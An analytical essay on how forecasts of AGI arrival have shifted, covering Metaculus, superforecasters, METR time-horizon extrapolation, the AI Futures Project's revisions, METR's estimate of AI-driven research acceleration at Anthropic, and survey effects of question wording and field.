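Days after GPT-4 came out, a commenter on Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, extrapolated the fall in Metaculus's forecast dates for AGI, the harder of the two questions. On a straight line, the forecast date would match the current date in October 2025. Instead, the forecasts leveled off, then moved up and down with the news. They fell to April 2030 in February 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By January 2026, the median was November 2033.

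Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, attributes the retreat to two disappointments. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code did not become good at messier jobs such as organizing an event, and much of their improvement came from longer thinking time, which companies couldn't keep multiplying without far more chips. He says he is unsure of this explanation. By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he was describing a swing back as models began to finish day-long programming tasks and make mathematical breakthroughs.

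Over the whole period since GPT-4, the harder date has moved by only about a year, so the expected wait has shrunk from eight and a half years to about four because time has passed. The easier date has moved back by 20 months. This may have more to do with the question's rules than with AI, because the question stays open until someone demonstrates all four abilities in one system or its developer credibly says that it has them. The XPT teams who doubted that anyone would bother with the Atari game may have been right.

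The medians aren't fully consistent, either. Metaculus users expect superintelligence 28 months after the easier milestone, but they expect the harder milestone 38 months after the easier one. This is probably partly because different people answer each question, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to read much into a particular month.

### Whether skill at geopolitics carries over

Superforecasters proved themselves on geopolitical questions, which have many precedents and resolve within months, so people can learn from their mistakes. Questions about AGI lack both advantages. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to such subjects, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Recent results have strengthened the objection,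 since Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than anyone else did.

The usual reply is that experts have no record of predicting AGI either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts equally accurate overall on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters also have less of a stake in AI's success, and the LEAP comparison suggests that they do respond to evidence. But the questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the overall tie is weak support for trusting superforecasters on AI.

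The objection most weakens the forecast of a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. Being well calibrated on elections doesn't help a forecaster decide whether to base an AI estimate on 66 years of failure or on a research effort that keeps doubling, and that choice can change the estimate more than twentyfold. In January 2023, the Samotsvety team, which had followed AI more closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. It used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. The two groups probably started with different assumptions about what AI progress resembles.

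## AI company researchers and trend forecasters: extrapolating measured progress

Trend forecasters measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate to estimate when it will reach the ability they care about. Many researchers at AI companies reason the same way, since they plan each new model by projecting how much it will gain from more computing power and data.

Computing power was the first trend that forecasters extrapolated. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a network as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The researchers who answered ESPAI that summer still put HLMI at 2060.

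The argument for treating a trend as the default is that it already reflects the obstacles researchers met along the way. Someone who argues that AI lacks a vital ingredient has to explain why that ingredient will be harder to supply than those that were missing earlier. But a trend doesn't show which point on it counts as AGI.

### From a trend to a date

METR's time horizon is the measure that forecasters extrapolate most often. In March 2025 METR found that the horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four. The calculation needs a starting horizon s, a target length L and a doubling time d:

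wait = d × log₂(L / s)

Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, and a year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 5.75 | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| A year of work | 9.33 | October 2031 | June 2029 |

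An error in the starting point changes the forecast dates only a little. If the true horizon in May was half as long, every date would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months depending on which doubling time is assumed. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it changes the whole wait proportionally.

The line may also curve. An AI that can work alone for a month might need few new skills to work for a year, so later doublings could come faster. If the first doubling takes four months, AI reaches the year-long target in June 2028 if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or in February 2031 if each takes 10% more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because changing only its assumption about the curve could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028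 to 2049. METR's model has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's.

Forecasters also have to use judgment to choose a target horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

### Extrapolating the speed-up itself

All the dates in the table assume that people keep doing AI research at the usual pace. If AI speeds up the research, each model helps build the next one sooner and the trend steepens. The August update therefore extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1.

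Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. He thought coding would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would move the date up to November 2027.

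Uplift is hard to measure. A METR experiment found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR (2026) warned that the result was unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most. Surveys probably overstate uplift. In a METR survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

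### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Many readers took the title as the team's median forecast, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Eli Lifland said in the podcast episode *50* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario showed what the team considered most likely, and that it was debatable whether this meant the median. The most likely single year can come well before the year by which the probability reaches 50%, because such AI might also take decades to develop.

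In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. Some mistook the model's default settings, which reflected Lifland's views, for Kokotajlo's own. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage.

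The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. The next table gives each forecaster's 50% date for the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

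Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its measurements and tested new models. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple formula, those two changes bring the date forward by nearly two years, close to the year and a half by which his forecast moved. About nine months of the calculated shift come from the shorter horizon, so a good part of the revision rested on his impression of the model.

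The August dates are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. The team also judged that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario, up from about 65% in the spring.

In November all the forecasters settled on 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. This is a harder target than an automated coder, since it includes choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In August even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

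| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research work it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less independent than the list suggests. The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up the team estimates for May.

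### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest reason for the November revision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

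The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's forecast. In December 2025 the team had moved its dates later, mainly because it expected smaller early speed-ups, and METR's finding undercut that reason.

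Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the researchers themselves. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
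2. Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help, perhaps ten times the original labor by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this result. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the first two steps give a labor speed-up of about 2.6 times.

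Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is a correction, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

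Anthropic's account was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

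### Dates from company leaders and researchers

The people who run AI companies, or work closely with them, have given dates for quite different things:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel laureates in most fields and works alone for days or weeks |
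| OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028, as a goal | An automated AI researcher |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 50% by 2030 | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 2026 | About 60% by the end of 2028 | AI that improves itself without human help |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | November 2026 | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown | AI much better than people at almost everything |
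| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 50% by 2040 | Full automation |

Legg hardly changed his forecast after GPT-4, since he had made it long before, mainly by extrapolating computing power. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 was the boldest when the company made it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

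Christiano's forecast changed a great deal. He helped invent the method that taught chatbots to follow instructions, and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023, some months after GPT-4, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture most of the sun's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was influenced by METR's finding and by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. He was not speaking for OpenAI.

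Erdil works at a leading AI company but expects full automation to take until 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed stock of chips by finding better ways to use them. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

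### Interests, believers and benchmarks

AI companies profit when investors believe that AGI is near, and Anthropic had just filed to go public when METR reported. This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's date, but it doesn't explain the November revisions well, because they came from outsiders. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. But outsiders have motives too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, which seems more urgent when timelines are short.

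A subtler problem is that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or spend their careers forecasting it. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count as evidence that some people there do expect it. This is logically right, but the evidence is weak because AI companies would employ some people who expect AGI soon whether or not it was near.

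Benchmarks may not resemble real work. When METR introduced the time horizon, it also scored its tasks for messiness, such as whether a mistake was irreversible or success was hard to judge. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones, which suggests that ability at messy work may lag without falling further behind. But these were mostly software tasks, so they are weak evidence about work such as managing a hospital ward.

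A reader who uses AI at work told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. The two positions are compatible because AI doesn't have to do this reader's job to speed up AI research, where much of the work is code and many results are easy to check. The objection is a better argument against the early automation of all white-collar work than against the early automation of AI research.

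Trends can also speed up or slow down. Spending on chips can't keep multiplying forever, and a forecaster who ignores this will eventually be wrong. But the most important recent change has been an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster who extended METR's original seven-month doubling time would have expected slower progress than occurred.

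### Did the November revisions go too far?

The most serious challenge to the revisions is about what caused Anthropic's speed-up. In a November comment on a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents then, since they weren't good enough. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, perhaps because it got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had. In that case, Anthropic's progress would continue at the new, faster rate but would not keep accelerating.

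METR partly agrees, since it thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It claims that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so an outsider can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. Another commenter, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the points quite well. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised a similar possibility in the spring, when Mythos was a single data point that an unusually large burst of computing power might have explained. Anthropic's later internal models make a jump alone less plausible.

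Even if the speed-up is real, superintelligence need not follow immediately. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of progress through extra labor rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, which imply that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have prevented such a doubling. He now expects AI research to become fully automated sooner than he did before. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, so he is less sure that progress would then accelerate explosively.

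Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks timelines should shorten but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He had already made most of his update based on what the companies were saying, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he found it odd that so many people needed METR to confirm it.

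Someone could easily accept most of the AI Futures Project's argument and still reach Mowshowitz's conclusion. For example, a forecaster might give a 65% chance that AI is driving the acceleration. If it is, she gives a 65% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and if nostalgebraist is right instead, she gives 20%, so her overall forecast is 49%. Raising her confidence in METR's explanation to 90% would raise that forecast to about 60%, but most of the evidence that could justify the change is in the part of the report that Anthropic redacted.

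## How much disagreement comes from the field and how much from the question

Company researchers, economists and superforecasters have mostly answered different questions, so a gap between their dates may have little to do with their professions. AI Impacts has tested how much the question matters by putting two versions of it to machine-learning researchers in its surveys. The two versions produce dates much further apart than those from any two academic fields that surveys have compared.

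### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers, chosen at random, when machines could do every task (HLMI) and asked others when machines could do every occupation (FAOL). Their combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

The conflict is clearer in the raw answers. According to Adamczewski, the median researcher asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do all of them within 40 years (HLMI). The median researcher asked about occupations gave a 10% chance that machines could do all of them within 50 years (FAOL). HLMI would seem to imply FAOL, so if both groups held the same beliefs, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first.

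Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the versions besides the wording. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone answering about occupations might have allowed for a world war. This can't explain much of the gap, however. Around 2050, the combined forecast is a little over 50% for tasks and about 20% for occupations. For disruption alone to account for that, researchers would have to see a 60% chance of a disaster derailing science within three decades.

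The other difference is in the preceding questions. People who answered about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named and dated an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just dated one of the hardest jobs, they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. Nobody asked the HLMI group to think of the hardest task, so many of them may have read "every task" as something like "nearly every task".

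That looser reading could make a large difference. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked about several levels of automation. The median respondent thought that in 25 years AI systems would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that in 50 years they would be able to do 99%.

An older survey suggests that asking about occupations doesn't by itself produce late dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040, earlier than the date researchers gave for tasks in 2023. The two surveys had different respondents, but the contrast fits the idea that people give late dates when they think about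 the last job to be automated rather than about jobs in general.

It is also possible that some researchers don't see the two milestones as connected. They may feel that a judge or a nurse does something that no list of tasks would include, even though the survey told them to ignore any advantage of being human. The distribution of answers offers some support for this. When Adamczewski worked out the chance each respondent gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The answers about tasks never split so sharply. Some people in the low cluster may have been imagining something they doubt machines will ever do.

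Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions, partly because he found that the task result had received far more publicity than the occupation result, and gets a median date of 2073. Pooling corrects a bias in how people cite the survey. But if the two groups were imagining different things, 2073 is a forecast of neither, and it is probably better to give both dates where there is room.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

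The form of the answer also affects forecasts. In 2023, people who estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed years put the 50% date 17 years later than people who named the year themselves.

The effect is just as clear for a familiar job like retail sales. When researchers were asked for the year in which there would be a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople, only about 15% named a year after 2043. But when others were asked for the chance by 2043, about half said 50% or lower. For full automation, the median respondent who named years expected the chance to reach 10% in 40 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 10% in 50 years.

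Nobody has established why this happens. Perhaps people asked when the chance will reach 50% assume that it will do so fairly soon, while people asked for the chance within 20 years cautiously give a small number. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the field's HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, so anyone who compares a survey that asked for years with one that asked for probabilities could mistake a difference in form for a change of opinion. Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the dates themselves, since a forecast that depends on trivial changes in the question can't be very accurate.

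### When a share of votes became a probability

Even careful forecasters can misreport a result as the answer to a different question. In its first round in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Nobody can check objectively which description fits best, so the organizers asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

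A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the panel, correctly objected that nobody had asked for probabilities. Suppose Nadia is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while Viktor thinks there is a 46% chance that half of the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. Viktor's expected share is also 23%, so they could give the same answer even though Nadia sees no chance that half of the panel will choose "rapid".

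Panelists had to choose the best match among three scenarios, so the percentage for "slow" also includes those who expected less progress than the slow scenario described.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also relies on a future vote, but it avoids the first problem because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority rather than the vote share.

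### What LEAP found when it compared fields

LEAP is the best test of whether fields disagree, because it puts identical questions to all of them at once. The organizers drew up a list of prominent candidates for each of the four fields, and the economics list included many people who study AI. The table shows how many took part:

| Field | Candidates listed | Completed at least one survey | Share |
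|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

These counts cover 280 of the panel's 339 experts, grouped by how the organizers found them. For the results, Murphy's team regrouped experts by where they currently worked, so an academic computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry.

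Over the first three rounds, the differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant, and no field consistently predicted faster or slower progress. The questions covered subjects including mathematics, electricity use, drug discovery and companionship. If economists were generally more skeptical of AI than computer scientists, they should have forecast slower progress on many of these questions.

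The panel did find differences between experts and the public, so its questions were able to detect disagreement. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

Still, groups of about 60 people can't reliably detect a modest gap. Suppose the dates given by people in the same field typically fall 20 years from their average. At the usual standard of significance, a comparison of two such groups would detect a true difference of 10 years about four times in five, but would miss a difference of five years more often than not. LEAP's result is therefore good evidence against a gap of several decades between its four fields, but weak evidence against a gap of a few years.

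The evidence about AGI is also indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its spring 2026 results gives one median AGI date for all the experts, without separate dates for the four fields. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers to other questions, so it is reasonable to infer that they expect AGI at about the same time. But an economist could agree with a computer scientist about electricity use in 2030 and disagree about AGI in 2050.

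### Older surveys sorted people in other ways

Müller and Bostrom approached four groups and received 170 replies. Their results by group were:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
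| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

Most attendees of the philosophy conference did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Even so, their median date was only two years from that of the most-cited AI authors. The outliers were the attendees of the AGI conferences, who mostly did technical work too but were distinguished by their commitment to building AGI.

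Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machines. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, and 35% chose "embodied systems", meaning AI with a body. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know whether people who thought a body was crucial would give later dates, but they found no relevant link between the approach people favored and the date they gave. This is some evidence against the assumption that a person's theory of intelligence determines their timeline, although a small survey could miss a weak link.

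Early surveys show how much the choice of conference can matter. In 2006, organizers of a conference marking 50 years of AI research polled attendees on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing a Turing test by 2040. Some of this difference comes from the question, because simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing for human in conversation. But AI Impacts notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably highly selected for optimism, which must also explain some of the difference.

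The computer scientist Toby Walsh compared two technical fields with outsiders in a survey published in 2018, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize. The median date for human-level AI was 2065 among 200 AI researchers, 2061 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 people who had read an online article about an AI beating professionals at poker. The roboticists' date was slightly earlier than the AI researchers', even though roboticists see machines struggle with doors and stairs. Walsh's non-experts were more optimistic than the experts, whereas LEAP's general public is less optimistic than experts. The most likely reason is that people who click on such an article are not typical of the public.

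Gruetzemacher's team measured the effect of the meeting more exactly, by comparing people at a conference on human-level AI with people at two general AI conferences. After allowing for job, region and gender, the team found that those at the human-level AI conference expected a wait about half as long for a single system that could do 90% or 99% of human tasks. Whether someone was a student, an academic, an engineer or an executive made no clear difference. All of these characteristics together, including the conference, explained only 6–16% of the variation in the median forecasts, and the rest was between people who matched on all of them.

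### Splitting the spread into its sources

The same kind of calculation can separate a person's own uncertainty from disagreement between colleagues and differences between fields. Let T be a possible AGI date from one person's forecast, p that person's average date, f the average for the person's field and μ the average for everyone. Then

T − μ = (T − p) + (p − f) + (f − μ)

This only says that the distance from the overall average is the sum of three steps. Squaring both sides and averaging over all the dates, people and fields gives the total variance, a standard measure of spread. Squaring also produces products of different steps, but these average out to zero. A person's possible dates fall as far above p as below it on average, so T − p cancels out for each person. In the same way, p − f cancels out within each field. What remains is

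total variance = average of (T − p)² + average of (p − f)² + average of (f − μ)²

In a hypothetical example, two fields of equal size have average forecasts of 2045 and 2055, so each is five years from the overall average of 2050. People typically differ from their own field's average by 20 years, and each person's forecast also has a spread of 20 years.

| Source | Typical distance | Squared | Share of total |
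|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty | 20 years | 400 | 48.5% |
| Disagreement between colleagues | 20 years | 400 | 48.5% |
| Difference between the fields | 5 years | 25 | 3% |
| Total | | 825 | 100% |

A gap of 10 years between two professions accounts for only 3% of the spread in forecasts. If the dates follow a bell curve, there is a 36% chance that a randomly chosen member of the field with later forecasts would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen member of the other field.

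The same calculation can include the effect of wording. If half of the people answered about tasks and half about occupations, and their average dates were 69 years apart as in ESPAI, the wording would contribute about 1,190 units, or 60% of the total if the other two spreads stayed the same. The 17-year gap between asking for years and asking for probabilities would contribute about 8%. The real share for tasks and occupations is surely below 60%, because ESPAI's respondents differ from one another by far more than 20 years, but it is hard to imagine a difference between professions having nearly as large an effect.

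LEAP's actual figures resemble the invented ones. Across all the questions that let panelists express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The published figures don't divide the 51% into disagreement within fields and disagreement between them, but since the differences between fields were small, nearly all of it must be between people in the same field.

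The proportions depend on the question. In Karger and colleagues' survey of economic forecasts, personal uncertainty made up 84% of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. LEAP's 49% is an average over many subjects in its first three rounds, before the panel gave dates for AGI, so the split for AGI could be rather different.

Variance is also a poor measure when a few people give extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. Half of their respondents put the 50% date at 2040 or earlier, yet the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was 153 years. A few very late dates would make people in the same field seem to disagree widely and shrink the share of variance due to the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reduced this problem by analyzing the logarithm of the number of years until each person's forecast date, so that the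 step from 20 years to 40 counts as much as the step from 200 to 400.

### Who is missing from the comparison

LEAP has no category for cognitive science, so its finding doesn't extend to the profession whose arguments seem to differ most from those of AI researchers. Older surveys hardly help. Only 14 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents named psychology or cognitive science as their main discipline, compared with 107 for computer science. That group is too small to reveal much, and the published results don't give a separate date for it.

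The closest comparison is a survey about consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely it was that someone would create a computer system with subjective experience by 2040. The median was 50% among 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 35% among 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 15% among seven professional forecasters. These gaps are larger than any LEAP reports between its fields, but the groups are tiny and the sample probably favors people who take the idea of conscious computers seriously.

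The question also differs from one about AGI in a way that probably matters. Someone can expect AI to do every job and still doubt that it will feel anything, and philosophers have professional views on that point. A forecaster's field may matter more when the forecast depends on a theory taught in that field. If so, cognitive scientists could differ from computer scientists on AGI more than economists do, since many cognitive scientists hold theories about what general intelligence requires.

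Asking a few members of a profession what their colleagues think is not a reliable substitute for a survey. Caviola and Saad had each participant guess the median answer of their own group. The philosophers and other academics came close, with an average guess of 33% against an actual median of 35%, but the AI specialists guessed 32% on average when their actual median was 50%.

People from different professions who answer such surveys may also be more alike than their professions are. Müller and Bostrom invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to be sure.

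Self-selection could make fields seem to disagree less than they do. Suppose that 20% of engineers and 70% of linguists expect AGI around 2090, and that everyone else in both professions expects it around 2045. The average is then 2054 for engineers and 2076.5 for linguists. If people with the earlier date are five times as likely to join a panel on AI as people with the later one, the engineers on the panel will average 2047 and the linguists 2059. Even if everyone on the panel answers honestly, it will show a gap of about 12 years between the professions, when the true gap is more than 22.

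LEAP's participants may not represent their fields because of how they were recruited. At most 11% of the candidates in any field took part, many of the economists had chosen to study AI, and participants' recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Murphy's team reweighted the answers so that the panel matched the candidate lists on observable characteristics, and its main conclusions held. But reweighting can't recover the opinions of people who declined because they thought the subject was silly, unless those opinions correlate with one of those characteristics.

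The survey may also make panelists' forecasts more similar. LEAP shows them background information and, where possible, past figures for the quantity they are forecasting. For AI-assisted working hours, it showed everyone a starting figure of 2%, which a later version of the source raised to about 4%. An economist and a computer scientist who both start from 2% will tend to give more similar answers than if each had started from their own impression. This helps panelists make informed forecasts, but it makes the panel a weaker test of how much the two professions disagreed before joining it.

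## Whether theories of intelligence led to predictions that were too slow or too fast

LEAP can't show whether a theory of intelligence helps people forecast AI, because most of the people with the strongest theories aren't on its panel. Their published predictions are a better test when they name a date or a task. In the 1950s and 1960s, theorists mostly overestimated how fast AI would progress, but since about 2018 they have more often underestimated it.

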